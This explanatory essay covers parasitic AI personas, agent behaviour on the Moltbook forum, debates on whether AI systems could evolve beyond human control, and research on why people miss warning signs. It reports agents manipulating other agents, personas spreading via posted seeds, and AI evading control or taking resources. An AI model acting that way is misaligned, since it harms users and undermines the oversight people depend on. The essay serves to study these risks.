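Much of this evidence is what users chose to post online, so it gives little idea of how common the personas were. A published seed also doesn't prove that the seed worked on anyone. Lopez thought most cases looked parasitic, but considered many fairly benign and psychosis the exception.

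A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the word "parasitic", suggesting that users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism. Users may well have felt that way, but a host's motives don't determine whether a relationship is parasitic. A small bird feeding a cuckoo chick also seems to be caring for it. The better question is whether users ended up worse off, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

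Agents might also pick up habits or notes from one another. *Agents of Chaos* reports that unsafe practices passed between agents. OpenAI's agents built message boards, which shows that agents will leave text where others can read it. The largest dataset comes from Moltbook, the forum for agents.

### What happened on Moltbook

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity on Moltbook, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The number of agents rose from 149 on 30 January to more than 27,000 on 5 February, doubling about every 19 hours. In ecological terms, this growth came from introductions rather than reproduction. It occurred as the site attracted mainstream attention, and activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running most of the agents interactively.

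Within days the agents appeared to have built a society, complete with markets, governments and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. The researchers detected these by searching for keywords, so their figures for governance or trade show what agents wrote about and not what they set up. The interactions themselves were thin:

- Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions.
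- Nearly 89% of comments responded to the original post and not to another comment.
- No discussion went more than four replies deep.
- Almost half of the site's communities died within an hour of their creation.

Zhang and colleagues call this the illusion of sociality. Some ideas also appeared to spread because one owner was operating many accounts. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names, and 13.7% of all agents showed signs of coordination. Vote counts were equally unreliable. The top post had 730,718 upvotes on a site with about 27,000 agents, and another post described a flaw in the voting system.

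In the most relevant result, about 5% of responses to posts that tried to manipulate other agents went along with the attempt, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 17% treated it as an interesting philosophical point. To show that a habit had spread, researchers would have to follow the agents that went along and find that they behaved differently afterwards. The study looked only at what agents wrote on the site over nine days, so it is weak evidence either for or against contagion. An agent could have changed its behaviour later, or without ever replying.

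### Could AI systems evolve?

A population can grow through copying alone, but evolution has further requirements, which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced to three: individuals must differ, the differences must affect which ones survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. None of these requires DNA, so software could meet them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. They worry mainly about a shift from breeder to ecosystem scenarios.

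*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the researchers works, explains why they expect trouble. Evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and AI systems share resources with people, so one that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later take things people need. Imperfect control makes this worse because it eliminates the systems that are easy to control and leaves those that can escape. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in the same way. The systems would not need high intelligence, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the mammals it infects.

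Müller and colleagues compare AI development with animal breeding. Farmers selected animals for milk or wool, which had little effect on whether people could control them, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. If that ability also helps a system evade people, developers may be weakening their own control. As a remedy, Müller and colleagues propose that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

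In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich are less worried about current AI development. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that competition between developers would favour selfish AI. They reply that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, even for a process that barely resembles evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, make large changes by design and have some idea of what a change will do when they decide whether to keep it. This is closer to domestication, in which people can select for docility. But Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision.

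The dispute is therefore mostly about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues object that open models and agent templates are easy to copy and alter, so countless users influence which versions survive, which looks to them more like ecology than farming. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that these users are still choosing which versions to keep. Thousands of medieval farmers created crop varieties without a central plan, and someone who selects an AI for its ability to attack computers is a breeder with bad intentions.

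Boudry has a point about who is responsible, but the line between breeding and blind selection is less clear than this reply suggests. Suppose a website automatically promotes the posts that agents respond to most. Although someone chose that rule, nobody chose the kinds of post that do well under it. Boudry and Friederich's own framework allows for such cases, since it treats processes as more or less Darwinian.

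In their later reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour for thousands of years. That is true, but a dog that fails a breeder's expectations does much less damage than some AI systems could.

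The two sides disagree less about policy than about what will happen. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway. He expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. His argument is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but much less so about expensive damage short of extinction.

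### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Computers can copy text exactly in seconds, so it could spread far faster than any plant or animal. But similar behaviour can also appear in many places without copying. A flaw in a new version of a widely used model can reach every user on the day of its release, with no lag phase. Some spiral personas may have arisen separately because their users were all talking to the same model. If the model is the cause, the problem is more like a contaminated well than a contagious disease. The developer can fix the source, and tracing contacts between users will achieve little.

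**Variation.** Biological evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance, while a person or an agent can rewrite a file on purpose. An agent can also pass on what it has learned, another reason Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things. Other features of software could slow its evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without variation, so selection has no differences to act on. They also argue that selection is less effective when features pass freely between lineages.

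The evidence is thinnest for selection. Spiral personas that encouraged users to publish seeds presumably appeared in more places than those that did not, but this is only a first step. *Persona Parasitology*, a post on what the comparison with parasites predicts, suggests that if the personas still look much alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. For agents more generally, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Without these, a regulator could not tell when a group of agents had become feral.

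**Dependence on a host.** An agent's files do nothing without a model to run on, a computer and usually a paid account, whereas a rat on an island finds its own food and shelter. A spiral persona also needs a willing user. In this respect, both are more like parasites than weeds. People can therefore intervene at several points. A hosting company can close the server, a model provider can refuse the requests and a payment company can freeze the money.

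Veitch and Clout list the standard conditions for eradicating a species, which include putting the entire population at risk, removing individuals faster than they reproduce and preventing re-invasion. Meeting the first condition can take decades with weeds. If AI agents all depend on one provider's model, the provider can meet it in an afternoon by cutting off access, even without knowing where each copy is. Ecologists have no comparable tool, and this difference is the strongest reason to think that AI spread would be easier to reverse than biological spread.

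That advantage has limits. The provider has to recognise the unwanted agents among millions of legitimate ones or be prepared to cut off everyone. An agent could also switch to another company's model, or to an open model running on somebody's own hardware, where no provider could cut it off. Emotet, a piece of malicious software, also depended on servers. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized those servers and made arrests in 2021, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

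Preventing re-invasion may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back within days after users protested. Even if OpenAI had not restored it, the seeds users had posted would still have been online for anyone to try on another model.

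## Why do individuals overlook odd events or explain them away?

Catching a build-up early depends on somebody noticing an odd event and taking it seriously. Psychologists have studied several ways people can fail to do this even when they are alone and not influenced by others. Some people never see the event. Some have come to regard such events as normal, or trust the machine and stop checking. Others see the event clearly but settle on an innocent explanation, as the moderator of the German wiki did.

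Most of this research has nothing to do with AI agents, and a well-known result about gradual misconduct has not held up.

### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something obvious because a person is focused on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people counted how often a basketball team passed the ball, and many did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. But those viewers were doing an unfamiliar task, and experts at their own work might do better.

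In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist read five scans, each with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

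The radiologists were looking for bright nodules and the gorilla was dark, so they had some reason to pass over it. Expertise seems to have helped slightly. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* points out that none of the novices who did the task saw the gorilla, but it also argues that expertise can sometimes make people more prone to this kind of blindness.

The gorilla result is less worrying than it sounds, because a radiologist who overlooks a gorilla does the patient no harm. Some later studies used medically important objects, such as a large breast mass, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology. According to the same review, radiologists who find one abnormality may become less likely to find others.

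A programmer reading an agent's log to find out why a test failed is in a similar position to the radiologists, and could easily miss a line recording that the agent opened an account somewhere. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't explain the wiki case, because the moderator did see the pages.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change between one view and the next. Researchers usually produce it by hiding the moment of change behind a blank screen, since a sudden change in a still picture draws the eye. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people would also miss a slow change in full view. They showed people photographs in which one object, such as a chimney, appeared or disappeared, and asked them to click where the change happened.

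| How the object changed | People tested | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 9 | 97% |
| During a quarter-second blank | 13 | 57% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 11 | 64% |

The difference between the gradual change and the blank could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, in which objects changed colour, people found fewer gradual changes than changes hidden by a blank.

People could see a slow change, such as the chimney fading, if they happened to be looking at it, but it did not attract their attention. They found most of the changes, but they knew there was one to find, and people without that warning would probably do worse.

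Applying results from a 12-second film to an agent whose behaviour drifts over months is a large extrapolation, because over months people rely more on memory and records than on eyesight. Slow change blindness has also not been studied extensively, as Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) note in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*.

### Getting used to it

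A shifting baseline is a sense of what is normal that adjusts as conditions slowly change, so people do not notice the change. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly popularized the idea in 1995, arguing that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and so underestimated the long-term decline.

Baselines can also shift within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured this using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted weather posts in each county each week and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could test whether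 people who had recently had a run of unusual temperatures commented on them less.

Unusual cold in a cold season prompted extra posts about the weather at first, but after more than five years in a row it no longer did. The effect of humid heat faded even faster, although the estimates for heat were less precise. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier.

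Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still went with gloomier posts after five to ten years of exposure. People had therefore stopped remarking on weather that continued to make them feel worse. The researchers also applied the moving baseline to climate projections that assume high emissions. Although temperatures keep rising in those projections, about a quarter of the years this century would seem cooler than normal.

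Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will sit still in water that is slowly heated to boiling. The story is false, since a healthy frog that is free to leave will try to get out as the water becomes uncomfortable. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that intact frogs tried to escape at about 25°C, while frogs whose brains he had removed stayed where they were. Moore and colleagues evidently knew the story was false, since Climate Central (2019) links to a newspaper article of theirs with "Frogs don't boil" in its title.

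The frog story is also misleading about people, because the frog doesn't feel the heat, whereas the Twitter users apparently felt the bad weather but no longer thought it worth mentioning. If people get used to odd agents in the same way, they'll report fewer incidents even if the agents behave as badly as before. A fall in complaints would then be poor evidence that the agents had improved.

The timescale for weather is unlikely to apply to AI agents, because hardly anyone sees what an agent does on a server, whereas everyone feels the weather. Agents also came into wide use only in early 2026, so most people have no earlier sense of normal agent behavior to compare with.

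People can still notice sharp extremes. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* used survey answers from 1,605 people about how 2022 compared with earlier years. Those who had experienced more record-hot days were more likely to rate the daytime heat as worse. The effect was small, less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for ten extra record days, and the study found no significant effect on belief in climate change.

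People might react differently to misconduct than to the weather in the studies above, which nobody causes on purpose. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people tolerate cheating more readily when it grows in small steps. In the first study, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw the estimates climb by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14.

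From round 11 on, both groups saw identical estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these estimates, while the other group approved 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%.

The payments make these approvals hard to interpret. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, but each estimate had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and they lost $5 if the check found it was too far out. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an average loss of 50 cents, so someone who knew the estimate was false could still sensibly approve it. The payments were the same in both groups, so they cannot explain the gap, but some approvers may have noticed a problem and approved the estimate anyway.

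A more serious problem is that a direct replication of one of the studies, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote "I have lost faith in the paper's claims" on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors explain where their data came from. Separately, The Atlantic reported that a Harvard investigation had found Gino responsible for research misconduct in four papers, which Gino denies. Whatever happened in those papers, the failed replication is reason enough to stop treating the 2009 result as good evidence that people are slow to object to gradual misconduct, though that may still be true.

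### When odd things become rarer or commoner

People's standards for what belongs in a category also depend on how often they meet examples of it. In the first of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students each saw 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and judged whether each one was blue. At the start, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students this share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

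The effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common or offered $10 to the five most consistent students. It was also about as large when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they became rare gradually, so it did not depend on gradual change.

More complicated judgements shifted in the same way. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When people reviewed 240 research proposals and unethical ones became rare, they rejected more borderline ones. By analogy, someone who reviews agent logs and finds fewer and fewer real problems may start to report harmless quirks. So people can overreact to odd events as well as overlook them.

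If odd behaviour built up, however, examples would become more common. Levari and colleagues tested that case too, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. This result bears most directly on gradual risk because, if it carries over to odd behaviour, people who see many odd acts will count only the oddest as odd. But it comes from 22 students judging dots, with no consequences for being wrong.

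Other research seems to contradict the finding about rare examples. In simulated baggage screening, people missed many more guns and knives when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the difference between these findings depends on whether people are told if their answers were right. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%.

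| Blue dots become | Feedback after each answer | Effect on in-between dots |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer | No | People call more of them blue |
| Rarer | Yes | People call fewer of them blue |
| Commoner | No | People call fewer of them blue |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes how people adjust their answers. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms. People who get feedback can see this, so they answer "blue" less often. People without feedback may notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and compensate by answering "blue" more often.

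This would also explain how frequent false alarms wear down attention. Someone who investigates odd agent behaviour and finds a harmless cause every time naturally learns from that feedback to investigate less. The effect of feedback can also last. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback did not broaden their standard after the feedback stopped.

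Investigating less is sensible if missing a real problem does about as much harm as wasting an evening, but not if it does far more. Experiments with dots and shapes can't show how many false alarms it takes before a supervisor stops looking. Participants spent only a second or two on each answer, whereas looking into an agent's behaviour can take hours, so false alarms may discourage supervisors sooner.

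### Trusting an agent that usually works

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it has worked well so far. Psychologists studied it long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, for example, described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to supervise it, but they lose the practice they need to step in when it fails.

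Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming to have an agent write six short pieces of code. Two were correct. Two had faults that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The other two had silent faults, meaning the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

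Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

Programming skill helped people fix the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the agents' mistakes.

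Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled an AI citing a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. These numbers are small, and overall people did about as well before seeing a visible failure as after it, so this is only weak evidence that attention fades.

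Many agents ask permission before they act, which is meant to keep their users involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this can cause approval fatigue, where users have to approve so many requests to keep the agent working that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. To users, each request is like an alarm that is nearly always false. Each request also interrupts the users' own work, which they are trying to do while they supervise.

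Experiments on supervision probably make people look more vigilant than they are in one respect, because problems are much more common in the experiments than in ordinary use. Four of the six pieces of code in *Looks Fine to Me* were faulty, and seven of the 18 assistant actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) went beyond what the task required. The baggage experiments suggest that people miss more problems when they are rare. On the other hand, participants had little at stake, and a programmer whose own product might break could check more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies more generally for mostly using artificial tasks.

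People may be even less likely to catch odd behaviour than silent faults, though the experiment didn't test this. A careful user has a reason to test whether code meets the requirements they set. If an agent does the job properly but also leaves messages on somebody's wiki, its user has no such reason to check.

### Explaining events one at a time

Dissanayake and colleagues found that some participants came across evidence of a fault and misread it. This is the closest these experiments come to the case of the wiki moderator, who saw something odd and concluded that it was spam. That conclusion was reasonable for any single page, but people who judge each event separately never combine the weak evidence from each, so they can miss a problem.

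Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that stray agents are behind some odd activity. Suppose also that each new sign is three times as likely if agents are responsible as if they are not. The rule for combining such evidence is:

odds after *n* signs = starting odds × 3ⁿ

One sign raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.3%, so the innocent explanation is still almost certainly right. Seven signs raise it to about 69%, and ten to about 98%. But someone who explains away each sign and goes back to 1 in 1,000 before considering the next will get 0.3% every time, and could see a hundred signs without becoming suspicious, even if they judged each one correctly on its own.

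The calculation works only if the signs are independent, meaning that each adds new information. A thousand nearly identical pages should not count as a thousand signs, because one spammer with a simple program could have made them all. Anyone who counted each page separately would soon be convinced that agents were behind every ordinary wave of spam. A page that replied to another page would have been a better clue than another near-copy, because spam pages rarely reply to each other.

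People also can't combine signs they haven't seen. The moderator could see only one wiki, but volunteers later found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites. Even with perfect reasoning about the wiki's pages, the moderator would not have known about the posts on other sites.

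## Why do groups and organisations fail to act on signs they have seen?

People in a group often do less about an odd event than one person would do alone, because each takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well, or leaves the matter to them. Organisations share this problem, and they can also come to treat an oddity as normal after they have studied it, survived it and recorded it as acceptable.

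### The smoke-filled room

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited Columbia University students to an interview and had them fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, whitish smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of someone first noticing it. By then the smoke was thick enough to obscure the students' vision.

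| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors told to ignore the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, and they decided independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually did so in 38%, which is what one would expect if each student's chance had fallen to about 15%. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is much too large to be luck.

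In the essay *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) quotes the researchers' account of what the silent students said afterwards. All of them had decided that the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several thought it was smog meant to simulate a city. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and they were apparently not bothered by this. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

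Being with others also made people slower to notice the smoke. Students on their own typically noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people keep their eyes on their work when others are around so that they don't seem to be staring.

### Why company makes people passive

One explanation is that people treat others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with two companions sees smoke and thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire. If each companion is twice as likely to stay calm when there is no fire, seeing both stay calm lowers that chance to 20%. This reasoning is good if the companions have judged the smoke independently. But if all three are waiting to see how the others react, their calm is not evidence about the smoke. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

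Another reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this by having students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. They then heard what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure, but was actually a recording. Of the students who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were. The students could not see anyone else's reaction, so other people's calm cannot have misled them. Diffusion probably matters less in the smoke-filled room, because a student who left the reporting to others would still be breathing the smoke.

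People may also be afraid of looking foolish. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because the students didn't mention it. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which a woman who had stayed in her seat said she had been "looking for some sort of reaction from someone else". She may have been embarrassed, or she may have been trying to find out whether the smoke mattered.

Grace doubts that the embarrassment is about fear in particular, since it would feel almost as awkward to walk out of a silent group because banknotes were falling past the window. Leaving first may amount to asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. Someone could announce that they are leaving because they are unreasonably cautious, which admits fear but makes clear that nobody else need come. This should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they dread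 asking others to follow and being ignored. Grace guesses that it would make leaving easier, though nobody seems to have run the experiment.

### Where the effect weakens

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies from the 1960s to 2010, covering more than 7,700 people. On average, people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise those faster and with less doubt.

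The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer's team in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Bystanders to real public conflicts behave even less like the people in the smoke-filled room. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed security footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious assaults. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would. Earlier studies based on police files put the figure at 11% in one case and 74% in another, so the result depends heavily on the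 method of counting.

The manuscript version, *Intervention Is the Norm in Real-Life Public Conflicts*, acknowledges that it defined helping broadly, counting even a calming gesture. But the cameras recorded no sound, so the researchers could not count people who shouted at the attacker to stop. The footage came from city centres with many bars, and people may behave differently elsewhere.

These results are consistent with the laboratory ones, because a large crowd can make it likely that someone will act even when each person is reluctant. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so roughly three-quarters did nothing. If 16 people each had the 15% chance of acting inferred from the smoke-filled room experiment, and decided independently, someone would act more than 90% of the time.

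Groups seem to respond best to an emergency when their members can't watch one another. The psychologist Daniel Stalder re-examined a 1981 review of the bystander experiments and corrected a small miscalculation in it. When communication between bystanders was restricted, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person, and the chance rose as the group grew. When bystanders could communicate fully, larger groups did not make help more likely.

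Odd behaviour by an AI agent is usually much more like smoke in a room than a street fight, because it is ambiguous, nobody is visibly in distress, and the people who see it can often tell that others have seen it and done nothing. So research showing limits to the bystander effect is reassuring mainly about obvious emergencies.

### The argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the smoke-filled room experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People still leave the building because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish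 for leaving.

On this view, there will be no such alarm for AGI because people can argue about every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it looked. Experts are no help either, since even the people closest to an invention misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. People who wait for clear signs will therefore act too late.

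The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if everyone had agreed in advance what it would mean. AI systems have since reached that standard, and people still disagree about how close AGI is, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

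Grace objects that even fire alarms don't work this way. In the filmed rerun, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once somebody in a safety vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms. Grace thinks alarms mostly help people who are asleep or in another part of the building, and that they also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement.

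In Grace's account, people normally escape danger without an alarm. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Worry about genetic engineering spread this way in the 1970s, from a few scientists to a safety conference, although other scientists opposed them throughout.

Grace also asks whether the groups in the smoke-filled room were wrong, since there was no fire and people on their own may be too easily alarmed. This is a fair challenge to the idea that groups are always biased, but it is hard to accept for this experiment, because the students didn't know that the smoke was harmless and telling someone about it would have taken only a minute.

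Grace is right that literal alarms often fail and that concern can build without one, which undermines Yudkowsky's picture of a society paralysed until the end. But his narrower claim still holds that ambiguous signs rarely become clear on their own, so people who wait for agreement may only be waiting for one another. Yudkowsky offers a useful test for people who feel too uncertain to act, which is to imagine that everyone else held the same uncertain view and thought it right to act. If that removes their reluctance, the evidence was not the real reason for it.

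Grace's examples come from concerns that grew, and historians seldom record the ones that died out early. One of Grace's stories shows how a concern can die out. A group of colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city, joked about bombs, heard only more jokes in reply, and changed the subject. Anyone who had been worried presumably became less worried. Grace stayed worried but looked into it quietly on a phone, so the others did not benefit. This kind of exchange also depends on people being together, and people who come across the stray work of AI agents on different websites usually are not.

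Both accounts allow for people to build an alarm by deciding in advance what will trigger it and what everyone must do when that happens. Nobody looks frightened for writing such a rule months earlier, or for following it. Organisations that do dangerous work have many such rules, but they also have procedures for setting them aside.

### How NASA came to accept burnt O-rings

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

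The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers expected hot gas never to damage these rings. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned more than a millimetre into a ring about seven millimetres thick. According to Vaughan, the response followed a sequence that NASA and its contractor then repeated for years:

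1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They formally acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. They investigate the damage.
4. They formally accept the risk, with reasons.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely.

The safe return seemed to confirm the reasoning, and the next sign was judged by the new standard. After the 1981 flight, the engineers blamed a flaw in the putty that protected the ring, and tests showed that a ring could still seal with nearly twice as much damage. The standard changed from allowing no damage to allowing damage within a limit.

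In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, soot showed that gas had blown past the main ring in a joint. On a flight that April, a main ring failed to seal at all, and the gas began to burn the backup ring. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

Vaughan's main claim is that this involved little or no rule-breaking. The engineers reported the damage, analysed it and presented their reasons at formal reviews. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, and only a comparison with the original design would have shown how much the standard had changed. Vaughan therefore rejects the popular account that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

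The evening before the launch is harder to fit into this account. Freezing weather was forecast, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, noting that rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

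In that discussion they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious link with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above had damaged rings, as did all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

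Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, and the engineers could not prove from their data that cold was to blame. That is plausible, but it is a different problem from normalisation, because the engineers had recognised the danger and could not persuade those in authority to act.

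### Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA faced a similar problem 17 years later, with only 16 days to solve it. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film did not show what damage the foam had done.

Foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had adequate pictures. The original design rules did not allow this, but all of those shuttles had landed safely, and managers had come to regard foam damage as something to repair between flights. A computer model predicted that the debris might break through the wing's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage, even though this piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than those the model's makers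 had tested.

Engineers tried three times to get pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, which would have required the military's help. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for such pictures, found no one who did, and dropped the matter. They wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had reversed the normal burden of proof by making its engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

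*Columbia* broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven people on board died. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

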